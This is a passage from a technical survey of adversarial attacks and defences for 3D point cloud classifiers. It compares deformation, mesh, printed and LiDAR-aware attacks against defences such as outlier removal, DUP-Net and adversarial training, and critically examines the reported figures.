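Replacing the points with small gradients weakens the attack least, because moving them slightly hardly affects the loss. But the 524 points that stay may already form clumps, which the attack can't spread out, and errors in the rebuilt surface can still leave bare areas.

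The comparison below uses the same number of steps and the same step budget of 2, with and without resampling.

| Network | Ordinary attack | With resampling | Ordinary attack, after outlier removal | With resampling, after outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.1% | 97.5% | 56.9% | 81.6% |
| PointNet++ | 100.0% | 98.4% | 44.4% | 86.7% |
| DGCNN | 42.0% | 76.0% | 22.6% | 69.1% |

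On PointNet and PointNet++, resampling lowers the attack's success rate without a defence by less than two percentage points and makes the attack much harder to remove. On DGCNN, it also raises the success rate without a defence. Liu and colleagues don't explain this increase, but new points give DGCNN new neighbours, which may help an attack that would otherwise have stopped making progress.

Resampling also creates points that have no originals to compare them with, so the L2 norm of the perturbation is undefined and only each step has a limit. The attack can't use momentum for the same reason. A tester would have to measure the result by its distance to the clean surface. These attacked clouds are meant to have visibly different shapes, so the success rates don't show whether small changes would work.

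In the extended version of GeoA3, Wen and colleagues control spacing by adding the uniformity measure as a penalty with a weight of 1. After each step, they also move every point onto the line that passes through its nearest clean point along that clean point's normal. If two attacked points have the same nearest clean point, they end up on the same line and may collide.

The uniformity term can't always push such points apart. The number of points in each ball has zero gradient except when a point crosses the ball's edge, so the useful gradient comes only from the spacing between points. That gradient is also zero when the ball contains exactly the expected number of points.

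### The 2025 comparison

*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* compares several of these methods with its own weighted gradient attack, WAAttack. All the earlier attacks were rerun for this comparison on the same server. The results below are for untargeted attacks on DGCNN with ModelNet40.

| Attack | Success | Chamfer (× 0.0001) | Hausdorff (× 0.01) | L2 norm | Time per cloud |
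|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 100.0% | 22.96 | 2.87 | 1.388 | 74.66 s |
| GeoA3 | 100.0% | 10.60 | 0.59 | 2.198 | 83.65 s |
| GSDA | 100.0% | 7.86 | 0.75 | 1.935 | 102.14 s |
| SI-Adv | 100.0% | 14.91 | 1.96 | 1.096 | 0.75 s |
| CIM | 99.7% | 14.89 | 2.21 | 1.093 | 1.19 s |
| WAAttack | 99.7% | 3.20 | 0.55 | 0.332 | 0.18 s |

Searching for a weight makes an attack much slower. GeoA3 takes about 110 times as long as SI-Adv, close to the ratio of their gradient computations (5,000 to 50). WAAttack is faster than SI-Adv, although the same paper lists its time as 0.24 seconds in two other tables.

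WAAttack and GeoA3 have almost the same success rate. WAAttack's Chamfer distance is less than a third of GeoA3's, but their Hausdorff distances are close. On PointNet, GeoA3 has the lower Hausdorff distance, 0.56 against 0.78. This may be because GeoA3 penalises its worst point directly, while WAAttack moves the most sensitive points farthest. In the WAAttack paper's test on DGCNN, the method's weights greatly reduced the Chamfer distance and the L2 norm but slightly increased the Hausdorff distance.

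GeoA3 has the largest L2 norm in the table, although its Chamfer distance is among the lower ones. Its points move by a root mean square of about 0.069, and many of them probably slide towards the original positions of other points. The Chamfer and Hausdorff terms don't penalize this.

Running the earlier attacks under the same conditions makes the comparison fairer, but the results then depend on how well those attacks were set up. SI-Adv's Chamfer distance on DGCNN was 6.33 in the paper that introduced it, less than half the 14.91 here. Different networks, scaling or stopping rules could explain the gap. CIM's results in this table are almost identical to SI-Adv's, but the table has no measure of curvature, which CIM tries to preserve.

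The actual Hausdorff distances may also be larger than the reported figures. WAAttack's L2 norm corresponds to a root-mean-square movement of about 0.010 per point, so it is hard to see how its worst point could be only 0.0055 from the clean cloud. The figures make more sense if the paper squares its Hausdorff distances, as GeoA3 does. The worst point would then be about 0.074 away in a typical WAAttack cloud and 0.077 in a GeoA3 cloud. Both distances exceed the average spacing between points on a unit sphere and are large enough for a point to stand out.

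Low distances are therefore poor evidence that the attacked objects look plausible. If the paper uses squared distances in both directions, the chessboard tabletop would have a Chamfer distance of 2 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.01 in the units of the table. Both are lower than the distances for all six attacks, even though the tabletop's surface is rough everywhere. The paper's evidence for its claim that WAAttack is hard to notice consists of these distances and some pictures chosen by its authors. A better test of whether a fast gradient attack can replace GeoA3's slow search would be to score the same attacked clouds for curvature and uniformity, and to show them to people alongside clean ones.

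## Deforming the shape as a whole, and what real objects and scanners allow

Penalties discourage neighbouring points from moving in different directions, but they don't prevent it. Deformation attacks avoid the problem by not letting the attacker move points individually. The attacker adjusts a small number of controls, and a fixed rule computes every point's displacement from them.

In the simplest version, control $k$ moves by $d_k$, and each point moves by a weighted sum of these displacements:

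$$x'_i=x_i+\sum_k w_{ik}\,d_k,\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_k}=\sum_i w_{ik}\,g_i$$

The weight $w_{ik}$ is usually large for points close to the control and small for distant ones. The second formula is the chain rule, which gives each control the weighted sum of the gradients of all the points it moves.

Suppose one control moves three neighbouring points with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and only the middle point is critical, with gradient (0.05, 0, 0). The control's gradient is then (0.04, 0, 0). If the control moves 0.1 in that direction, the points move by 0.1, 0.08 and 0.04. An ordinary gradient step would move only the middle point, so the change of variables also solves the problem that many points have zero gradient in PointNet.

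PGD can move the controls just as it moves points. If a point's weights are never negative and add up to at most 1, the point can't move farther than the control that moves most, so a hard limit on how far each control moves also applies to every point. Like Xiang and colleagues' attack, the attacks below mostly use an optimiser and penalties instead.

### Adversarial sinks and sticks

In the adversarial sinks attack, Liu and colleagues use movable points called sinks, which pull the nearby part of the cloud towards them. Sink $j$ starts at $s_j^0$ and moves to $s_j$:

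$$x'_i=x_i+\tanh\left(\sum_j (s_j-x_i)\,e^{-\left(\lVert s_j^0-x_i\rVert_2/\mu\right)^2}\right)$$

The exponential is a Gaussian weight that falls with distance from the sink's starting position, and $\mu$ sets how quickly it falls. The tanh keeps each coordinate's displacement between −1 and 1 and hardly changes small displacements.

Take a tabletop with a single sink that starts on the surface and rises by 0.1, and let $\mu$ be 0.2.

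| Starting distance from the sink | Weight | Rise | Horizontal distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.078 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.393 |

The tabletop rises in a smooth bump with no stray points, but the points also crowd together under the sink (last column). This happens even if the sink never moves, because the formula uses the arrow from each point to the sink. Replacing $s_j-x_i$ with the sink's own displacement, $s_j-s_j^0$, would keep the bump and remove the crowding. With many sinks, the sideways pulls partly cancel, so the crowding may be weaker in practice.

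Liu and colleagues use 30 sinks, so the optimiser adjusts 90 numbers instead of 3,072. They place the sinks near points with large gradients but far from one another, and set $\mu$ to seven times the average distance between nearest neighbours. On a unit sphere, $\mu$ would be about 0.39, so each sink affects a large part of the object. The optimiser runs for 20 steps, with penalties for moving the cloud or the sinks too far. On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet on 99.9% of clouds, PointNet++ on 99.8% and DGCNN on 100%.

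Liu and colleagues' adversarial sticks attack adds thin features instead of bending existing ones. It moves the 100 points with the largest gradients by up to 0.5 along each axis and joins each one to the surface with a straight line. It then takes points from elsewhere on the object to cover the lines. The attack succeeded on 93.8% of clouds against PointNet, 85.4% against PointNet++ and 83.2% against DGCNN. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding only a few features is effective, but 100 sticks per object is more than a few.

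### Deforming complex areas in HiT-ADV

HiT-ADV, which Lou and colleagues published in 2024, also moves the regions around chosen centres. It selects centres that affect the classification and lie where the curvature already varies a lot, since people should notice changes there least.

1. Spread candidate positions over the cloud by farthest point sampling and collect the neighbours of each.
2. In each neighbourhood, choose the point with the highest combined score for its contribution to the correct label and the variation in curvature around it.
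3. Keep the highest-scoring of these points as centres.
4. Adjust each centre's displacement $d_k$ and the width $\sigma_k$ of its region by gradient descent.

If $c_k$ is the position of centre $k$, the rule for moving the points is

$$x'_i=x_i+\frac{\sum_k G_k(x_i)\,d_k}{\sum_k G_k(x_i)},\qquad G_k(x)=e^{-\lVert x-c_k\rVert_2^2/(2\sigma_k^2)}$$

Unlike sinks, this rule uses the displacements themselves, so it doesn't draw points towards the centres. But because it divides by the sum of the weights, the movement never fades with distance. A single centre would shift the whole cloud by $d_1$. For example, two centres might be 0.4 apart on a tabletop, with one rising by 0.1 and the other staying still. With the same falloff as in the sink example, a point 0.4 from the rising centre, on the side away from the other, would still rise by almost 0.1, compared with 0.002 under a sink.

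The printed formula therefore doesn't confine the changes to complex areas, even though that is the main idea behind the attack. A flat panel far from all the centres will mostly follow the nearest centre. Anyone who implements HiT-ADV should check whether the code handles distant points differently.

Three penalties limit the deformation. One favours small displacements and wide regions, another favours narrow regions where the surface is complex, and the third is the Chamfer distance. Lou and colleagues compared this attack with earlier ones against PointNet on ModelNet40. Lower scores are better in the last three columns, and the neighbour distance in the last column is in units of 0.001.

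| Attack | Success | Curvature standard deviation distance | Uniformity | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 100.0% | 0.950 | 0.297 | 0.736 |
| GeoA3 | 100.0% | 1.711 | 0.292 | 0.717 |
| SI-Adv | 99.3% | 1.460 | 0.306 | 1.598 |
| HiT-ADV | 100.0% | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.745 |

HiT-ADV clearly leads on the curvature score, which is based on the same variation in curvature that it uses to choose centres and in one of its penalties. Without that penalty, its score rises to 0.883, close to that of 3D-Adv. On the other two scores, it has little or no advantage over 3D-Adv and GeoA3. On DGCNN, HiT-ADV also succeeded on every cloud, with a curvature score of 0.195 compared with 1.021 for 3D-Adv.

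### Cages and medial spheres

CageAttack, published in July 2025, puts the controls outside the object. Tang and colleagues surround the cloud with a coarse mesh, the cage, and write each point as a weighted average of the cage's vertices $c_j$:

$$x_i=\sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,c_j,\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j\lambda_{ij}=1$$

The weights stay fixed while the attack moves the vertices. If a point has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three vertices and only the first vertex moves, by 0.1, the point moves by 0.05. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, this attack would suit PGD with a hard limit on each vertex. Tang and colleagues instead use a penalty attack that optimizes the vertex positions.

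The cage begins as a sphere. The program divides it more finely where the points are dense or the surface is strongly curved, then spends 2,000 iterations fitting it to the object. This preparation has a large effect on the result. For PointNet with ModelNet40, the scores with and without it were:

| Cage | Success | Curvature change | Laplacian measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither divided nor fitted | 96.59% | 7.797 | 3.389 |
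| Divided only | 97.65% | 5.703 | 3.304 |
| Fitted only | 100% | 1.641 | 1.512 |
| Divided and fitted | 100% | 1.190 | 0.754 |

Fitting the cage closely to the object matters far more than dividing it. A loose cage gives little control over individual parts, so the attack probably has to distort more of the object to change the label. The complete version of the attack also succeeded on every ModelNet40 cloud for PointNet++, DGCNN and three newer networks.

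Another attack from July 2025, MAT-Adv, deforms a shape by changing the largest spheres that fit inside it (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*). The centres of these spheres form the medial axis, a kind of skeleton. On a chair leg, the centres run along the middle and the radii give the leg's thickness, so increasing the radii thickens the leg and moving the centres bends it.

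A neural network converts the cloud into 128 spheres, each with a centre, a radius and a list of learned features. A second network places eight points on each sphere and adjusts their positions to rebuild the cloud. The attack changes the centres, radii and features to cause misclassification, with penalties on those changes and on the Chamfer distance. In each iteration, it switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres so that it doesn't depend too much on any one sphere.

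The method is less purely geometric than its name suggests, because changing the learned features alters the rebuilt points even if every sphere stays the same. Rebuilding a cloud without attacking it does little harm to classification, lowering accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on four networks.

The attack's success on ShapeNet Part, a set of CAD shapes in 16 classes, depended on the budget per coordinate:

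| Network | Budget 0.18 | Budget 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 80.97% | 99.83% |
| PointNet++ | 98.90% | 100% |
| DGCNN | 99.27% | 100% |
| PointConv | 90.74% | 97.98% |

These budgets are large. A limit of 0.18 per coordinate lets a point move by up to 0.31, and 0.45 lets it move by up to 0.78, more than three quarters of the radius of a unit sphere. At the smaller budget, MAT-Adv's Hausdorff distance on PointNet was 0.055 and its curvature difference was 0.083. Tang and colleagues compare these scores with those of only two other attacks, both designed to transfer between networks. MAT-Adv had the lowest curvature difference, but PF-Attack had a slightly lower Hausdorff distance (0.051) and more evenly spaced points. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the spheres can be unreliable on thin parts and complicated shapes.

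### Fewer stray points, larger changes of shape

A deformation can pass most tests for defects and still be easy to see. Suppose a tabletop rises in a Gaussian bump 0.1 high, with the same falloff as in the sink example but without the crowding. Even on the steepest part, which slopes by about 23 degrees, neighbouring points are at most 9% farther apart than before. No point stands out from its neighbours, so outlier removal has little to remove. Yet the bump's height is twice the distance that Liu and colleagues allowed in their surface projection attack.

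The HiT-ADV and CageAttack papers evaluate the attacked shapes only with scores based on each point's neighbours, which largely fail to detect deformation of the whole shape. Testers should also measure the distance to the clean surface.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their pictures, deformation attacks leave fewer stray points but change the shape more. They also find visible distortions in HiT-ADV's fine details, whereas Lou and colleagues describe the same attack as imperceptible. Both groups were comparing their own attack with others. CageAttack did best in the small voting study described earlier, but participants did not say whether they could see the deformation.

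Larger changes may also help an attack transfer. Clouds that Mani-ADV made for PointNet fooled DGCNN 61.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for HiT-ADV, but Mani-ADV had a much worse curvature score. CageAttack seems to avoid this trade-off, reaching 68.6% with a better curvature score than either. But the curvature score can miss a large smooth bend, so it isn't clear how much smaller CageAttack's changes are.

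### From a point cloud to an object

A point cloud must be turned into a solid object before it can be printed. The object needs a connected surface that has a clear inside and outside and doesn't pass through itself. Very thin parts may also break. Adversarial sticks can't be printed as they are, because a line has no thickness. Sinks can make thin parts even thinner. If the sink from the earlier example starts on the upper face of a panel 0.04 thick, it pulls the lower face upwards more than the upper one, and the thickness directly below the sink shrinks to about 0.006.

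An attacker can rebuild a surface from the finished cloud, but this often destroys the attack. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) therefore introduces Mesh Attack, which changes the mesh directly. The program samples points from the mesh, classifies them and passes their gradients back to its vertices. A point on a triangle with corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ has the position

$$x=b_1v_1+b_2v_2+b_3v_3,\qquad b_1+b_2+b_3=1$$

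so corner $v_1$ receives $b_1$ times the point's gradient. A point at the centre of the triangle gives a third of its gradient to each corner. The attack also uses three penalties to avoid stray vertices and keep the mesh printable.

Moving the mesh's vertices keeps its faces connected, but the surface can still become rough because a fine mesh can have more vertices than the cloud has points. The mesh can also fold through itself. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) found such self-intersections in shapes made by Mesh Attack and warned that they can prevent printing.

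Their own attack, ε-ISO, aims to preserve lengths measured along the surface. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube preserves them, while stretching a rubber sheet does not. As a practical substitute, the attack penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, which at a vertex of a mesh is

$$K=\frac{2\pi-\sum_f\theta_f}{A}$$

where $\theta_f$ is the angle of face $f$ at the vertex and $A$ is the area around it. Six equilateral triangles that meet on a flat surface have angles adding up to $2\pi$, so $K$ is 0. At the corner of a cube, three right angles add up to only $3\pi/2$, so $K$ is positive. The whole side of a tube has a Gaussian curvature of zero, just like a flat sheet, so the penalty leaves the attack free to roll or bend flat parts.

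Miao and colleagues present a theorem that keeping the Gaussian curvature $K$ nearly the same keeps lengths nearly the same, but the theorem doesn't provide a useful guarantee. Doubling the size of a flat square leaves $K$ at zero everywhere but doubles every length. Their definition of "nearly the same" also includes a constant that can be arbitrarily large, so even doubled lengths can satisfy it. The attack has separate penalties for edge lengths and roughness, which probably prevent much of this stretching.

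Miao and colleagues tested the attacks without printing anything by sampling new points from each attacked mesh. The figures are success rates for targeted attacks on ModelNet40. They call the method of Tsai and colleagues the "KNN attack".

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN attack | 14.78% | 6.24% | 4.17% |
| GeoA3 | 19.65% | 11.20% | 8.24% |
| Mesh Attack | 88.10% | 94.79% | 66.79% |
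| ε-ISO | 98.45% | 99.58% | 84.16% |

Attacking the mesh directly clearly works much better than rebuilding it afterwards. The exact gap is less certain, because Miao and colleagues probably copied GeoA3's figures for PointNet and DGCNN instead of running the attack again on the same objects. The figures match those in Wen and colleagues' paper to the last digit. On PointNet, ε-ISO also changed the shape less than Mesh Attack, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0031 against 0.0054. Its Gaussian curvature difference was a twelfth as large, but ε-ISO was designed to minimise that quantity.

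### Printing and rescanning

Scanning a printed object removes any effect of sliding points along the surface, and may also remove roughness too fine for the scanner to resolve. Lou and colleagues add that an attack may also fail because it depends on the exact position or rotation of the digital cloud, which a new scan won't reproduce.

The size of the object determines how demanding this is. If an object 20 cm across fills the unit sphere, a displacement of 0.05 is 5 mm. At this scale, the chessboard pattern from the previous section has bumps and dents of 1 mm, with neighbouring points 5 mm apart. Scanner errors of around 1 mm can hide much of that pattern. The smooth bump of 0.1 would be 1 cm high and easy to measure.

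To prepare for rescanning, Miao and colleagues search during the attack for the rotations and other transformations that weaken it most, then adjust the shape so the attack works despite them. They call their method maxima over transformation (MaxOT). The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages over random transformations. In digital tests with rotated objects, MaxOT succeeded on 82.50% of targeted attacks on PointNet and EOT on 76.20%. This robustness required larger changes to the shape, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0074 for both methods, compared with 0.0031 for ε-ISO without rotations.

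They then printed 100 objects, 50 made with MaxOT and the corresponding 50 made with EOT, scanned them and gave the scans to PointNet. The reported success rates were 80.12% for MaxOT and 72.36% for EOT. A single trial per object can't produce these figures, since each of the 50 objects would count for 2%. Miao and colleagues may have scanned or sampled each object several times, but they don't explain the calculation. The gap between the methods is about four objects out of 50, which could easily be chance.

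The main result is more convincing because the attacks were targeted. A PointNet trained on CAD shapes often misclassifies real scans even without an attack, but poor scans alone would rarely have produced the chosen wrong label so often. However, the result applies to isolated objects and one network, and doesn't extend to cluttered rooms or to DGCNN.

Lou and colleagues adapted HiT-ADV for printing by resampling the cloud during the attack and searching for harmful rotations, shifts and changes of scale. They report that the objects still fooled the classifier after being printed and rescanned, and show individual examples. Tang and colleagues also printed and rescanned objects made with CageAttack, and report that "some samples" succeeded.

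| Attack | Test with real objects | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ε-ISO | 100 printed and scanned | 80.12% with MaxOT, 72.36% with EOT |
| HiT-ADV | Printed and scanned | Successful examples |
| CageAttack | Printed and scanned | Some successes |
| Sinks and sticks | None | Digital results only |
| MAT-Adv | None reported | Digital results only |

The examples for HiT-ADV and CageAttack show that the process can work, but not how often it does. These attacks are untargeted by default, so a wrong label caused by the scan itself would count as a success. A fair test would print and scan the unaltered objects in the same way, and count attacks only on the objects that the network still classified correctly.

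Liu and colleagues expect their sinks and sticks to survive scanning, but they have no physical test of this. The attacks do well against point removal, but this is indirect evidence at most, since deleting points doesn't reproduce a scanner's errors or hide whole sides of an object.

### What a LiDAR scanner can return

A LiDAR scanner sends out pulses of laser light and calculates how far each one travelled before it hit a surface. If the scanner is at $o$ and sends a pulse in direction $r_i$, a vector of length 1, the recorded point must be

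$$x_i=o+t_i\,r_i,\qquad t_i>0$$

Changing the surface changes only the distance $t_i$, so the point can move towards or away from the scanner but not sideways. To keep a displacement on its ray, an attacker can replace it with

$$\delta_i\leftarrow(\delta_i\cdot r_i)\,r_i$$

If the ray runs along the x axis and the attack computes a shift of (0.03, 0.04, 0), it keeps only (0.03, 0, 0). It then adjusts one number per point instead of three.

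This rule conflicts with attacks that slide points within their tangent planes. A point can move along both the surface and its ray only where the ray is tangent to the surface. SI-Adv can therefore produce clouds that look like good samples of an object but that a LiDAR scanner could not have recorded from the original position with the same rays.

Keeping each point on its ray still isn't enough, because a real surface has to explain all the returns together. One approach is to deform a mesh and calculate where the rays hit it. For a flat triangle with normal $n$ that passes through a point $q$,

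$$t_i=\frac{n\cdot(q-o)}{n\cdot r_i}$$

The formula is differentiable as long as the ray keeps hitting the same triangle, so gradients can pass from the returns to the mesh. In the formula, the measured change also depends on the viewing angle. If a surface moves 1 cm along its normal towards the scanner, a ray that meets it head-on becomes 1 cm shorter, while one that arrives 60 degrees from the normal becomes 2 cm shorter.

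A scanner gets no returns from hidden surfaces. From a distance it can scan only half of a sphere, so about 512 of 1,024 points spread over the whole sphere could not appear in its scan. An attack that changes the back of an object has no effect until the object or the scanner moves. A bump on the front can also hide whatever lies behind it. When the edge of the bump crosses a ray, the return jumps from the rear surface to the front one. The ordinary gradient does not capture this jump, as with the voxels discussed earlier.

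A scan captures less detail at greater distances. If neighbouring rays are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 7 cm apart at 20 metres and 21 cm apart at 60 metres. A narrow stick may fall between them, while a broad dent will affect several returns. The physical size of a perturbation budget also depends on the size of the object. If a car 4.5 metres long fills the unit sphere, a displacement of 0.05 is about 11 cm, which would be a substantial dent in a car door. On a small printed object, the same budget is only 5 mm.

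In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues developed an attack that includes the scanning process. According to Liu and colleagues, Cao's team made the conversion from a surface to simulated LiDAR points differentiable and used it to deform a basic box. The deformations were large and noticeable. This fits the expectation that small changes are hard to preserve through scanning, but dents also show up more on the flat sides of a box than on an irregular object. The attack targets driving systems rather than classifiers of single, complete objects, so its results don't show how often CageAttack or ε-ISO would succeed with LiDAR scans.

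## Judging a classifier's robustness from the attack results

An attack that fools a classifier proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but an attack that fails may have missed one. Adversarial accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker with the same budget. A weak attack gives a high upper bound, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the network is robust.

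### One step or two hundred

The PointNet with max pooling that Sun and colleagues trained on attacked clouds shows how large the difference can be. At a budget of 0.05 per coordinate, 200 steps of BIM left it with 24.3% accuracy, but a single FGSM step left it with 72.8%. About two thirds of the accuracy under FGSM was therefore due to the weakness of the attack. (The 16.1% under PGD may come from a different training run.)

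FGSM computes the gradient only once, so unlike an iterative attack, it can't adjust when other points become critical in place of the ones it moved. Training on attacked clouds may also have curved the loss surface so that the first gradient poorly predicts the loss 0.05 away.

The results of a black-box attack were another sign that FGSM was too weak. This attack starts from random perturbations, keeps the most harmful ones and varies them, without using gradients. With 2,000 queries per cloud, it lowered the same network's accuracy to 53.4%, compared with 72.8% under FGSM. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so white-box attacks should lower accuracy at least as much as black-box ones.

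Another check is to raise the budget until the attack can destroy the shape. Accuracy should then collapse. If it levels off at 30% no matter how far the points are allowed to move, the attack is probably failing because the gradient is unreliable.

### Outlier removal

Some defences leave the network unchanged and clean the cloud before classification. Outlier removal, often called statistical outlier removal (SOR), keeps the points whose average distance $o_i$ to their nearest neighbours satisfies

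$$o_i\le \bar o+\alpha\,s_o$$

where $\bar o$ and $s_o$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the cloud. Liu and colleagues use ten neighbours and $\alpha=1$. DUP-Net, a defence from 2018 that includes this filter, uses two neighbours and $\alpha=1.1$.

For 1,024 random points on a unit sphere, the points' average distances to their neighbours under the DUP-Net settings have a mean of about 0.07 and a standard deviation of about 0.027, which puts the threshold at about 0.10. If a typical point moves outward by 0.2, it ends up more than 0.2 from its neighbours, and the filter deletes it. A point that moves outward by 0.05 stays, because its average distance rises to only about 0.086. The filter therefore catches large movements but misses many of the size that attack budgets usually allow.

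Filtering also deletes clean points, because a random sample always has some sparse areas. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 14% of the points in an untouched cloud would exceed the threshold. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, filtering alone made PointNet misclassify 5.6% of the clean clouds it had classified correctly, and PointNet++ 11.0%.

The same 2020 experiments measured attack success rates on PointNet before and after filtering. All the attacks below use whole-cloud steps.

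| Attack | Step budget | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No geometric constraint | 2 | 99.1% | 56.9% |
| No geometric constraint | 1 | 96.9% | 46.6% |
| Points kept within 0.05 of the surface | 1 | 89.8% | 46.9% |
| Points resampled during the attack | 2 | 97.5% | 81.6% |
| Points resampled during the attack | 1 | 93.2% | 74.0% |

With the same budget of 1, the surface-projection attack and the unconstrained attack have almost equal success rates after filtering. The surface-projection result that is ten percentage points below the unconstrained attack in the first row was obtained with only half that attack's budget. Projection keeps points near the surface but not necessarily near other points, and one that slides into a sparse area may look like an outlier too. Resampling fills such gaps, which may be why the resampling attack survives filtering much better at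 both budgets.

Liu and colleagues ran all these attacks on the unprotected network and filtered the attacked clouds afterward, so the last column applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

### DUP-Net and an attacker who knows about it

DUP-Net removes outliers, then uses a network called PU-Net to increase the number of points, in this case to 2,048. PU-Net is meant to place the points on a natural-looking surface. PointNet then classifies the result. Sun and colleagues attacked the system with an optimiser that penalises the size of the change, first ignoring the defence and then accounting for more and more of it. They also ran 200 steps of PGD. The percentages below are adversarial accuracies.

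| Attack | PointNet alone | DUP-Net | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 86.3% | 0 |
| Optimiser, aimed at PointNet alone | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Optimiser, aimed at PU-Net and PointNet | 2.3% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Optimiser, aimed at all of DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, 0.01 per coordinate | 7.1% | 5.4% | not given |
| PGD, 0.05 per coordinate | 1.3% | 0.8% | not given |

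The drop from 84.5% to 0.0% shows what the attacker gains by knowing the defence. The attack in the fourth row is adaptive, meaning its design takes the defence into account. However, the optimiser had no fixed budget. The defence did not stop the attack but made it harder, since defeating DUP-Net took an average perturbation about twice as large as fooling PointNet alone.

The PGD results are not directly comparable with the optimiser's, because the optimiser sought a particular wrong label on 250 objects, while PGD accepted any wrong label. It is also unclear whether PGD took the defence into account, because the paper describes these attacks as naive in the text but adaptive in a caption. Either way, DUP-Net did slightly worse than the unprotected PointNet. Moving points by 0.01 per coordinate turns hardly any of them into outliers, and Sun and colleagues report that PU-Net is sensitive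 to small changes spread over all coordinates.

### Why deleting points does not stop a gradient attack

The filter either keeps a point or deletes it. Like the choice of neighbours in DGCNN, this decision has no useful derivative, but the attacker doesn't need one:

1. Run the filter on the current cloud and record which points survive.
2. Hold that list fixed and compute the gradient for the surviving points through the rest of the system.
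3. Move the points, then run the filter again before the next step.

This gradient leaves out only the effect of a point entering or leaving the list. Sun and colleagues compare the method to backward pass differentiable approximation, an technique from work on images that computes gradients by replacing a non-differentiable step with a similar differentiable one.

Blocking the gradient makes adversarial clouds harder to find but doesn't make the system classify any of them correctly. An attacker can approximate the step that blocks the gradient, search by querying the system, or make the clouds on another network and hope they transfer.

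The defence's deletions can help the attacker. GvG-PointNet++, a defended network from 2020, learns to predict a vector from each local group of points to the object's centre, and discards any group whose vector misses the centre by more than a set distance. At a budget of 0.05 per coordinate, PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy to 5.4%. When Sun and colleagues instead used PGD only to push the vectors off target, without using the class label, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They attribute this to the network discarding so many groups that too little remains to classify the object.

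Ma, Meng and colleagues designed an attack specifically against outlier removal in 2020, the joint gradient based attack (JGBA). Li and colleagues cite it when they note that outlier removal has become less effective as attacks have developed. In general, an attacker who wants to succeed both with and without a filter $F$ can add two gradients:

$$g_i=\nabla_{x'_i}L(X')+\nabla_{x'_i}L(F(X'))$$

If the filter would delete a stray point, that point gets a gradient only from the first term. The points that would take over its features get a gradient from the second term, so the attack can move both the stray point and its replacements.

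A cruder approach is to delete points at random during the attack, so that it can't depend on just a few of them. Liu and colleagues dropped 524 of the 1,024 points in each of 100 iterations. This raised the attack's success rate after outlier removal from 56.9% to 70.1% on PointNet, but lowered it from 44.4% to 40.4% on PointNet++. On PointNet++, the success rate without outlier removal also fell, from 100% to 59.6%. An attack that is only loosely adapted to a defence can therefore still make the defence look stronger than it is.

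### Adversarial training and pooling

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,X+\delta,y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximization finds the worst allowed perturbation of a training cloud, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation causes little loss. The training program cannot solve the inner maximization exactly, so it uses PGD to approximate the solution. For every batch, it attacks the current network and then updates the weights using the attacked clouds. If the attack is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

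Pooling matters because it determines which points the network learns from. With max pooling, each feature passes its training signal to only one of the 1,024 points. Sun and colleagues argue that this loses too much information, and tried alternatives that sort the values first. Suppose three points give a feature the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Sorting gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.2) whatever the order of the points. Learned weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then give a pooled value of 0.59, and all three points receive part of the signal. Max pooling corresponds to fixed weights of 1, 0 and 0.

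FSPool, an earlier method, learns a separate set of weights for each feature. Sun and colleagues introduced DeepSym, which passes each sorted list through a small five-layer network shared by all features. They trained each version of PointNet with seven steps of PGD and a budget of 0.05 per coordinate. The accuracies below are for ModelNet40, with 200 steps in the two iterative attacks.

| Pooling | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
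|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 72.8% | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Attention (a learned weight for each point) | 73.5% | 43.1% | 33.1% | 22.1% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 61.3% | 45.4% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (another sorting method) | 79.8% | 62.1% | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 33.6% |

A tester who relied on FGSM would choose max pooling, which has the highest accuracy under FGSM but the lowest under both iterative attacks. DeepSym is twice as accurate as max pooling under PGD and no less accurate on clean clouds.

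The paper's headline figure of 47.0% for DeepSym comes from a different training setup, which used 20 PGD steps per batch instead of seven. After a random start, only the 20-step attack can cross the whole perturbation budget. This stronger training attack may explain DeepSym's improvement, but max pooling seems to have gained little from it, reaching only about 18.5%.

These results are from 2020 and cover only PointNet and two similarly simple networks. Even the best version misclassified more than half of the clouds attacked within the budget.

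### A common benchmark

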